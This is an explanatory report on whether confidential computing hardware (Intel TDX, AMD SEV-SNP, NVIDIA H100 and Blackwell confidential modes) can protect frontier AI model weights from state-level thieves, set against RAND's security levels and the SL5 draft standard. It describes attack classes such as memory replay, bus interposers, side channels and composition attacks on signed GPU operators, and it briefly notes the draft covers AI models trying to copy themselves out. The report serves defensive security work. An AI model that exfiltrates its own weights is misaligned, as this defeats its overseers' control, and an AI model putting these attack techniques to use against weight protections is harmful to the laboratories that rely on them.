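# Can confidential computing protect frontier AI model weights from state-level attackers?

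## How confidential computing protects data in use

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that protect data while a processor is working on it. The processor sets aside an isolated area that the other software on the machine cannot read, encrypts any data it sends from there to main memory, and can issue signed evidence of which software is running inside. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA each have a version, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that use it.

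Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. The blogger elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all named confidential computing as a defence they want for their weights. The attackers they have in mind include the most capable states. Whether the hardware can stop such attackers depends partly on what happens when the weights have to be decrypted.

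### Why weights have to be decrypted

A laboratory can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, so a thief who steals the disk or taps the connection gets nothing useful. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a conventional machine still decrypts data to process it, leaving it exposed. To run a language model, the chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text. Ordinary encryption turns the weights into random-looking bytes, so the products would be meaningless. The server therefore keeps the unencrypted weights in memory for as long as the model is in service.

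On a rented server, the customer's programs usually run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. In a conventional set-up, the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, can read and write all of their memory and processor registers (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The host operating system and the provider's administrative tools have similar access. A cloud administrator can therefore read the weights, and so can an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. Providers respond with background checks and access logs, which discourage misuse but do not remove this access.

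Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and return a result that only the key holder can open, but it is slow. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, says performance overhead has kept such schemes from being widely used for general-purpose computation. *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on private machine learning, likewise favors trusted hardware over cryptographic computation because the hardware can work efficiently on plaintext. A large model is close to the worst case for this overhead because it performs billions of multiplications for each word it generates. The practical option for a frontier model is therefore to decrypt the weights inside a protected environment.

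### The isolated area and what it rests on

Confidential computing protects code and data in use by keeping them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated area enforced by the processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single process, meaning one running program. Two later designs, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues) describes the tradeoff between the two approaches. Code in a process-based TEE can't directly access operating system functions, so developers have to write it specially for that environment. Moving existing applications into a CVM takes much less work, but the TEE then contains an entire operating system as well.

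The trusted computing base is everything that must work as promised for the protection to hold, so a flaw in any part of it can expose the weights. A CVM removes the hypervisor, the host operating system, the boot firmware and the provider's management tools from that base, but much remains. For TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists the processor, several pieces of Intel-signed software, Intel's certificate service and all the software that the customer runs inside the CVM. Intel publishes source code for its modules, but customers still have to rely on Intel's assurance that the signed version matches the published code.

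Asad and colleagues give a comparable list for AMD and add the party that houses the running machine, which must refrain from invasive physical attacks on it. AMD's designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile but that the party housing the machine is not, although in today's clouds the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machine.

To run the CVM, the host must still schedule it, allocate its memory, and carry its network and disk traffic. The host can also pause the CVM or shut it down, and neither Intel nor AMD guarantees that a CVM will stay available. Shutting down the CVM does not let the host steal weights, but the host's control over timing and memory helps it observe the CVM's activity, which is the starting point for side-channel attacks.

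### How a distant party checks the machine

Attestation lets a laboratory tell a real CVM from an ordinary machine whose software falsely reports that it is one. The hardware signs a report identifying the chip and the firmware and software running on it.

The process starts with measurement. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data: change one byte and the fingerprint changes, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. On AMD chips a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, computes such a fingerprint as it loads the virtual machine into memory page by page. In outline, with SHA-384 as the hash function, the running value after page *i* is

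$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}(d_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

Each value feeds into the next, so the last one, called the measurement, depends on what the host loaded, where it put it and in what order. In a typical launch, according to Asad and colleagues, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the first small file system, the boot command line and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads, unless the measured software checks them. TDX has four extra registers for recording such later checks. Software in the CVM can add to them as it boots, and each addition hashes the new entry together with the old value, so nobody can erase an earlier entry without detection.

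Next, the CVM requests a signed report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing. These bytes can hold a hash of a random number that the verifier has just sent and a public key that the CVM has just generated. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key ties the report to an encrypted channel that ends only inside this CVM.

On AMD hardware, the Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware version. Intel hardware needs an extra step. The processor first produces a local report with an authentication code that only the same processor can check. An SGX enclave written by Intel checks the code and then signs the report with the attestation key, producing a "quote" that outsiders can verify. *SoK* (2025), a survey of CVMs in public clouds, traces the certificates for that key up to Intel's certificate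 authority.

The verifier then works through the evidence. For an AMD report, Asad and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Read the chip's identity and firmware version from the report, and fetch the matching certificates from AMD.
2. Follow the certificates up to AMD's root key, compare that root with a copy stored in advance, and make sure that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
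3. Check the signature on the report.
4. Check the contents: the measurement equals the expected one, debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough, and the 64 bytes match the random number and the public key.

A verifier that stops after the third step knows only that some genuine AMD chip signed something. For the fourth step, the laboratory has to work out the expected measurement beforehand. Its build process must therefore produce the same files byte for byte every time, because a stray timestamp in one program is enough to make the measurements differ.

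A correct attestation report identifies the software that started, but it does not show that the software is safe, since a backdoored system image also has a valid measurement. Nor does it provide evidence about a break-in after launch. The report is trustworthy only while the attestation key stays secret, because a thief who has the key can sign false reports. These limits matter for model weights because the key management service uses the report to decide whether to release the key that decrypts them.

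### How the memory encryption works

Protected data is unencrypted in the processor chip's registers and caches. An encryption engine in the chip's memory controller encrypts all of it on the way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a different key for each CVM. The hardware generates these keys, and no software can read them.

Intel and AMD both use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles 16 bytes at a time. Intel (2026) describes a mode called XTS, which AMD also supports on its newer server chips, and which mixes the memory address into the result. For plaintext *P* at address *a*, leaving out some detail:

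$$T = E_{K_2}(a), \qquad C = E_{K_1}(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

Here *E* is AES encryption, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are keys that stay the same while the CVM runs, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *C* is the ciphertext stored in memory. *T* makes the same 16 bytes encrypt differently at different addresses, so an attacker gains little by copying ciphertext from one address to another. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such a scheme deterministic.

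A toy example, with made-up two-character ciphertexts, shows what follows from that:

| Step | Event at address 100 | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CVM writes YES | 7f |
| 2 | The CVM writes NO | c2 |
| 3 | The CVM writes YES | 7f |
| 4 | An attacker puts c2 back, and the CVM reads NO | c2 |

Someone who watches the first three steps cannot decrypt anything but learns that the value changed and then changed back. Wilke shows that, with enough such observations, an attacker on AMD machines could recover secret encryption keys. The last step works because the memory also lacks freshness, the guarantee that it returns the latest value written. The right key produced c2 for the right address, so c2 decrypts without an error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

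Chip makers use access rules to guard against both weaknesses. Under TDX, a host that tries to read a CVM's memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If the host writes to that memory, the hardware clears an ownership mark on the part that was written to, and the CVM halts when it next reads that part. SEV-SNP records the owner of every memory page in a table and blocks the host from writing to the CVM's pages. It originally let the host read the ciphertext, but newer AMD chips can hide it, and a CVM can require this feature.

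These rules apply to software, not to a device on the wires between processor and memory. SEV-SNP stops a hostile hypervisor from replaying old data because the hypervisor has to go through the ownership table. Asad and colleagues list replay among the attacks that SEV-SNP closes, but this does not hold for physical attacks on memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues considered an attacker with hardware on the memory bus and found that the encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and the current version of SGX provides no freshness, meaning it cannot detect replayed data.

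TDX has an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check code with each small block of memory to detect altered ciphertext. But the code is stored in the same memory modules as the data, so an attacker can restore an old block together with its old code. Cheng and colleagues therefore state that TDX has no defence against physical rollback. Intel says its XTS encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access.

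Stale data endangers model weights indirectly, through the tables that control which software may read which memory. An outdated entry in those tables can let the host read the weights. The weights themselves do not change while the model answers questions, so an old copy is identical to the current one.

### Why designers gave up the integrity tree

Early versions of SGX could detect when an attacker replaced a block of memory with an older copy, a property called freshness. The encryption engine combined a counter with the block's address at every write, so the same plaintext never produced the same ciphertext twice. Each block had an authentication code computed partly from its counter, and a tree of further codes protected the counters. To pass off an old block as current, an attacker would have had to replace every level of the tree, including the root, which was stored inside the processor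 where the attacker could not reach it.

The tree took up memory and slowed memory access, because the processor had to check a path through it at every read and update that path at every write. Wilke puts the storage overhead at roughly 25% and notes that Intel capped protected memory at 256 MB, shared by all the enclaves on a machine. Chhabra, Alameldeen and colleagues reported that even the best designs of the time slowed memory-heavy benchmarks by a factor of 2.3 on average. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte, about four thousand times the old limit, and at the same overhead its tree would take up another 250 GB.

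*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel's engineers removed the integrity tree. Each extra level of the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight but added another memory access. Removing it kept every protection against software attackers but gave up integrity and replay protection against hardware attackers. Data stays confidential from hardware attackers only if they see the ciphertext once and cannot watch it change. This trade-off was sensible for a bank worried about its cloud provider's software, but it removes the protection that matters most to a laboratory worried about a foreign intelligence service with a technician in the building.

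Researchers have tried to restore freshness at scale. *SecScale* (2024) proposes a processor that uses data first and verifies it a moment later, and replaces the single tree with many small sets of codes. Wilke observes that industry has not adopted academic proposals for improving the tree, and has weakened cryptographic guarantees to improve performance.

### From SGX to the first confidential GPU

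The blog Unmitigated Risk traces sealed hardware for running sensitive code back to smart cards and to the tamper-responding modules that IBM sold to banks in the 1990s. SGX brought the idea to ordinary Intel processors in 2015. The blog argues that Intel designed SGX for copy protection on desktop computers, where one user owns the whole machine, and that the industry then applied it to shared cloud servers, for which it was poorly suited. AMD designed for the cloud from the start, introducing memory encryption for virtual machines in 2016, encrypted registers in 2017 and the ownership table of SEV-SNP in 2020. In 2021 Intel announced TDX and released the version of SGX without the integrity tree, which raised the limit on protected memory from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor. None of these designs covered GPUs, where large AI models do their heavy arithmetic, so the weights still had to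 leave the protected area to be used. NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, began shipping with the feature in July 2023.

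## Setting the standard: what a state-level attacker can do and what protection requires

Whether this hardware protects model weights well enough depends on who is trying to steal them. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and defines five security levels (SL) to match them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale and applies it to research secrets.

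| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
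| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

"State-level" therefore covers two very different kinds of attacker. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5. Both kinds of attacker have legal cover and can intercept communications. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but it is less confident about SL5 systems, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

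RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including unpatched software, bribery, leaked radio emissions, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. It also warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing. A state that has already paid for a stock of unknown software flaws, or for an informant at a supplier, can reuse them at little extra cost.

The scale is a set of reference points drawn from interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed most about its top end. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that it underestimates what states can do, because most state operations never become public.

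### Where confidential computing enters RAND's levels

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available". RAND attaches conditions to it:

- The hardware has to withstand physical attack.
- The key that decrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only code that people have audited and signed, and that code must have no way to output the weights.

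The condition on code is necessary because attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. For instance, the program might have a debugging command that saves the model to disk.

RAND's condition on the key is stricter than common practice. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which a key-management authority holds the model keys and releases them to machines that pass attestation, so a copy of the key exists outside the TEE that runs the model. This design arguably meets RAND's condition only if the key service runs in hardware at least as well protected as that TEE.

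RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on two points, one of which was the value of confidential computing. But in mid-2024, when GPU support was immature, RAND called the technology "nascent and not production-ready." RAND's directions were also brief. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, has since published a more detailed design with Anthropic.

Even a perfect TEE would meet only part of RAND's standard. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, and SL5 requires eight. SL5 keeps every SL4 measure and adds others, including a completely isolated network, countermeasures against side channels and mathematical verification of key hardware.

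In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company serving millions of customers over the internet would have trouble operating within those limits.

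### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

RAND's levels describe security measures in fairly general terms. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is turning the highest level, SL5, into a technical standard. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its organisers say in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier laboratories falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

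The task force published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion, state infrastructure and access built up over decades. These are RAND's OC5 figures, not an independent estimate of what states can do. The draft goes beyond the theft of weights to also cover sabotage, research secrets and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The web edition, updated on June 4, 2026, is still version 0.1.

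The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves". Despite the name, these are not TEEs but sealed-off sections of a network, each inside a single building. Other rules limit how much data can leave them, who can enter the building and which suppliers the laboratory may use. For the accelerators inside, the main requirements are as follows:

- The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and host software cannot override those settings even with administrator rights.
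- Hardware encrypts all data that passes between chips, so that a tap on the connection yields only ciphertext.
- A dedicated secure component stores the accelerator's keys, including an identity key embedded during manufacture, where the host cannot read them.
- At start-up the accelerator accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records what it loaded for use in attestation.
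- Tamper protection covers every place where weights sit unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory.
- The accelerator checks a signature on all code before running it, down to the small routines, called operators, that perform steps such as multiplying two matrices.

Most of these requirements are meant to keep the accelerator secure even when an attacker controls the server around it. Current products do not achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the CPU. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's design can therefore endanger weights on an NVIDIA chip.

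When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator must also cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. When results leave, it must finish encrypting them before restoring that access. If it does either in the wrong order, the host can briefly read plaintext.

Signing every operator does not prevent what the draft calls a composition attack. Suppose one signed operator copies data between parts of memory, and another sends the contents of an output area to the host. Both are harmless in normal use. But a hostile host that can choose their order and inputs could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them out, without running any unsigned code.

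Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no defence against this. They suggest that firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, or that the laboratory could merge many small operators into a few large ones and verify that no combination of the large ones leaks weights.

The draft is vague about tamper protection. It requires network encryption devices to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, but it sets no comparable level for accelerators and leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. Its acceptance tests check that memory isolation blocks the host, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all of them and still be vulnerable to an attacker who extracts its secrets with a probe. Two laboratories could therefore both claim to follow the draft while having very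 different levels of physical protection.

### What the chip makers exclude

Chipmakers promise the broadest protection against software attacks. AMD and Intel designed their CVMs to withstand a hostile host, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) and Google's review of TDX 1.5. NVIDIA says nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure should be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control".

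In October 2025, academic researchers reported a physical attack that broke the confidentiality of encrypted server memory using an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and its memory modules. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It had given the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about an attack that requires access to the motherboard. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the interposer research did not change its "out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks".

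Makers sometimes fix flaws that their threat models exclude, but customers have no promise that they will. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access and lay outside the company's threat model. AMD released updates anyway as an extra layer of defence.

NVIDIA's exclusions go beyond the hardware to include vulnerable inference code inside the CVM and "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, or physical attack". The administrator exclusion is important because RAND's list of attacks includes bribery and extortion, and a state that recruits the right employee may not have to attack the chip.

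Customers are largely responsible for defending against side channels. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks, classes all the techniques involved as known and out of scope, though it points to newer processor features that help against some of them. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) gives similar advice, saying that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if its developers follow Intel's guidance. Google's review of TDX also excluded attacks that reveal memory access patterns, so it provides no evidence that TDX resists them.

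*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, counts "basic physical attacks" as in scope. Its examples include monitoring the memory bus, which is what an interposer does. It excludes attacks that need "long-term and/or invasive access to hardware", along with tampering during chip manufacture or when the maker installs a chip's keys. A buyer who relied on the consortium's definition would expect protection that Intel and AMD expressly decline to promise.

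The consortium's stated goal is only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "an economically or logically viable attack", and it concedes that nation states may weigh such considerations differently. An OC5 attacker, with a budget of $1 billion and a strong interest in one model, can afford an operation that would make no sense for a criminal.

The chip makers' own notices contradict the claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide for AI users, repeats this claim by the digital-asset firm Vaultody.

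The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers confidential computing too weak to protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It says customers who face that threat should avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and use confidential computing as an extra safeguard on dedicated hardware.

The written promises of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not meet RAND's conditions even at SL4, because none of them covers physical attack. A laboratory can still try to meet the condition on physical attack with guards, locked rooms and hardware that detects tampering. The table compares the requirements with the chip makers' promises. The first six rows come from the SL5 draft, the seventh from RAND's SL4 conditions and the last from RAND's SL5 measures.

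| Requirement | What vendors promise | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | NVIDIA: host administrators cannot read weights through normal platform control | On Blackwell, isolation depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted links between chips | Varies between accelerators | NVIDIA excludes physical attack, which would include tapping a link |
| Protected key storage | Intel and AMD: software cannot read the memory encryption keys | No promise against someone who extracts keys by physical means |
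| Verified boot and attestation | All three: signed evidence of the firmware and software that started | The consortium excludes tampering during manufacture and key installation |
| Tamper protection wherever weights are unencrypted | None from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | The laboratory has to protect the servers itself |
| Signatures on all accelerator code | NVIDIA: signed artifacts and measured builds | Vulnerable inference code is excluded, and composition attacks have no defence |
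| Weight key generated and kept inside the TEE | NVIDIA: the key authority releases keys only after attestation | A copy exists outside the TEE, and a compromised key administrator is excluded |
| Resistance to side channels | Intel and AMD: advice to developers, plus some newer AMD features | AMD and NVIDIA exclude side channels, and Intel relies on the customer's software |

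## Choosing the accelerator: what GPUs and other AI chips encrypt and isolate

In its standard form, NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CVM and extends its protection to the GPU. The weights travel from disk into the CVM, then to the GPU's memory and, for a large model, between GPUs. The hardware encrypts them at some of these stages and only controls access to them at others. Access control can stop hostile software, but it can't stop a state-level attacker from reading unencrypted weights with a probe on the wires.

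### From disk to GPU memory

The weights begin as an encrypted file. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes how the CVM first passes attestation, and a key service then sends the decryption key directly into the CVM's protected memory. The CVM decrypts the file there. The CPU's memory encryption then protects the weights, but it does not guarantee freshness.

The weights then cross PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and add-in hardware. A GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory, so the NVIDIA software in the CVM encrypts the weights again and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the host can also read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into GPU memory.

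This second encryption is stronger than the kind that protects the CVM's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it uses AES in a mode called GCM, with a 256-bit key and a counter that changes with every message. In outline, for the *n*th message:

$$(C_n,\ t_n) = \text{GCM}_K(IV_n,\ P_n), \qquad IV_{n+1} = IV_n + 1$$

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* the ciphertext, *K* the key, *IV* the counter and *t* a short check code. Sending the same weights twice produces different ciphertexts. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any counter value the sender supplies, so if an attacker replays an old message, the check code no longer matches and decryption fails. PCIe traffic is therefore protected against replay, unlike the CVM's main memory.

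While a model runs on a data-centre GPU such as the H100, its weights sit unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the GPU chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 relies entirely on access control to protect data there. The GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region and blocks direct access from outside. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it can no longer reach any memory outside it. Data can leave the region only through a few controlled routes, mainly the copy engines, which encrypt it first. Before the GPU passes to another customer, it deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

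NVIDIA left out memory encryption because it considers it highly impractical to open the package and probe the connection between the chip and HBM. But the SL5 draft requires tamper protection for that connection.

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so operators divide it among several GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. When the model answers questions, the weights mostly stay in place and the GPUs exchange intermediate results. Some training methods also send weights over NVLink. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, don't encrypt NVLink traffic, but the newer Blackwell GPUs can.

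| Stage | State of the weights | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and network | Encrypted | A key that the key service releases only after attestation |
| CVM memory | Encrypted in the memory modules, plain inside the processor | The CPU's TEE |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Encrypted, with detection of tampering and replay | Session keys shared by the driver and the GPU |
| HBM on the H100 | Plain | Access control inside the GPU |
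| NVLink | Plain on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | On Hopper, only the physical security of the server |

Nertney and Mandakolathur list protecting PCIe and DDR memory against interposers among NVIDIA's goals. NVIDIA's encryption covers PCIe, but the DDR modules are on the CPU side, and Intel and AMD both exclude interposer attacks on that memory from their security guarantees.

### How the GPU starts up and identifies itself

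All of this depends on the GPU running genuine firmware. Several small processors on the GPU start in sequence, and hardware checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before it runs. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. A third processor, SEC2, handles security tasks such as wiping memory. Some boards carry a separate chip that also checks the first processor's firmware. But an old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a laboratory also needs attestation.

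Next, the driver in the CVM and the GPU System Processor use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a shared secret. They do this through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private number with a value received from the other. Both compute the same secret without sending it, so the host can relay the messages but cannot compute the secret itself.

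Gu and colleagues found that an H100 derives 44 session keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight logical copy engines, each of which has four keys to cover two transfer directions at two privilege levels. Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks, but anyone who obtains the shared secret can derive all of them.

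Starting confidential mode also activates a PCIe firewall. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and set the GPU's control registers and read its memory over PCIe. The firewall blocks access to the protected memory and most of the registers, leaving a few open for basic management.

The GPU then produces its own attestation report, separate from the CPU's. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. The GPU mixes that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key. A verifier running in the CVM works through the evidence as follows:

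1. It checks a chain of five certificates, using its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate so that a tampered driver cannot substitute another.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It checks the signature on the report, which holds 64 measurement records.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.

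If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and it begins accepting work. The reference values come from NVIDIA, so a match means that the GPU runs what NVIDIA released, though the release may still have flaws. The GPU's report also needs to be accompanied by a trustworthy CPU report, because TEE.fail, which describes an interposer attack, used stolen CPU attestation keys to undermine GPU attestation too.

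### What researchers found exposed on the H100

NVIDIA publishes little about how these parts work. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design from patents, talks, forum posts and NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only major component with public source code. They modified the driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, which a hostile host would control. They presented an updated version of the work, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference.

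The researchers tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. Roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of those 1,042 were dangerous. They asked NVIDIA to explain why each one has to remain visible.

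They then examined six routes data takes between the CVM and the GPU, including CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for running programs on its GPUs.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The driver's requests and the replies | The contents are encrypted, but the queue's bookkeeping is plain. The host can track commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them |
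| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Driver data | Timing separates 4,096-byte transfers from much smaller ones |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | A visible pointer moves with each fault, which the researchers rated low risk |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU | One set-up channel has an unprotected queue, though signatures should stop altered commands from running |
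| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | The host can read the orders and tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown, because the relevant NVIDIA software is closed |

None of these findings exposed any weights. Most concern traffic information, such as timing and order, which could help an attacker follow what the model is doing. The unprotected completion signals look more serious because, if the host could falsely signal to the driver that a wipe had finished, sensitive data might remain in memory that the driver treated as clean. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack, and the GPU also wipes itself on reset.

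The last row matters most to a laboratory, because the weights take the CUDA path. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetching the right session keys and calling the encryption library, but they had to infer the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a test on a newer chip. Copying 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CVM produced 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, about what one would expect if the software encrypted the whole transfer. This supports NVIDIA's account of bulk copies in that direction, but it is not an audit of CUDA.

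Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the queue bookkeeping and hiding the timing differences. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper mentions no reply. Newer NVIDIA drivers do have two keys dedicated to memory wiping, whereas an earlier version reused a more general key. One of the new keys was still unused when the researchers looked, and they suggested NVIDIA might later use it to encrypt the wipe orders.

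### Why a compromised CVM defeats the GPU's protection

The GPU's defences depend on the CVM being uncompromised. The driver in the CVM negotiates the shared secret, derives the session keys and passes some of them to CUDA. The local verifier that checks the GPU's attestation report also runs there. An attacker who takes over the CVM can therefore instruct a copy engine to send the weights out of protected memory, encrypted with a key the attacker holds, without breaking the GPU's firewall or its encryption.

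The same applies to an attacker who can only read the CVM's memory, if the leaked memory includes the session keys. The known attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs therefore also put the GPU's contents at risk, even when the GPU works as designed. A laboratory that buys NVIDIA's newest accelerator still has to choose the host CPU with equal care.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Hopper's confidential modes give a CVM either one GPU or, under Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs, which NVIDIA attributes to performance, according to Gu and colleagues. Anyone who can tap the links or switches can read that traffic. The hypervisor cannot read it through the ordinary PCIe route, so Hopper is still useful against remote attackers.

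Blackwell adds NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the feature in August 2025, but NVIDIA (2025) still limited each Blackwell CVM to one GPU in that month's release notes. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running eight B200s, a data-centre Blackwell model, with encrypted NVLink.

The August 2025 release also could not replace session keys on Blackwell while a CVM was running. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode had the same limit, and NVIDIA warned that a sophisticated attacker with full access to the system could record the ciphertext and try to break the key. Its workaround was to shut down the CVM and start a new one. Laboratories that keep a model in service for months should check whether their driver has removed this limit.

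Blackwell's hardware also supports a more direct connection to the CPU. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, let a CVM give a verified device access to its private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues note that Linux added initial support for this in version 6.19, in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid found in June that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their system. The direct connection should speed up transfers and leave fewer structures in shared memory, but it will also give the GPU direct access to the CVM's private memory.

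Sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts the weights in HBM. Asad and Grunseid write that weights on their B200s stay encrypted in GPU memory. However, they measured speed and did not audit security, and their own list of what the system encrypts includes PCIe copies, GPU commands and NVLink but not HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur never say that the B200 encrypts HBM. They do mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this phrase might refer to data stored in those memories or only to data moving in and out of them.

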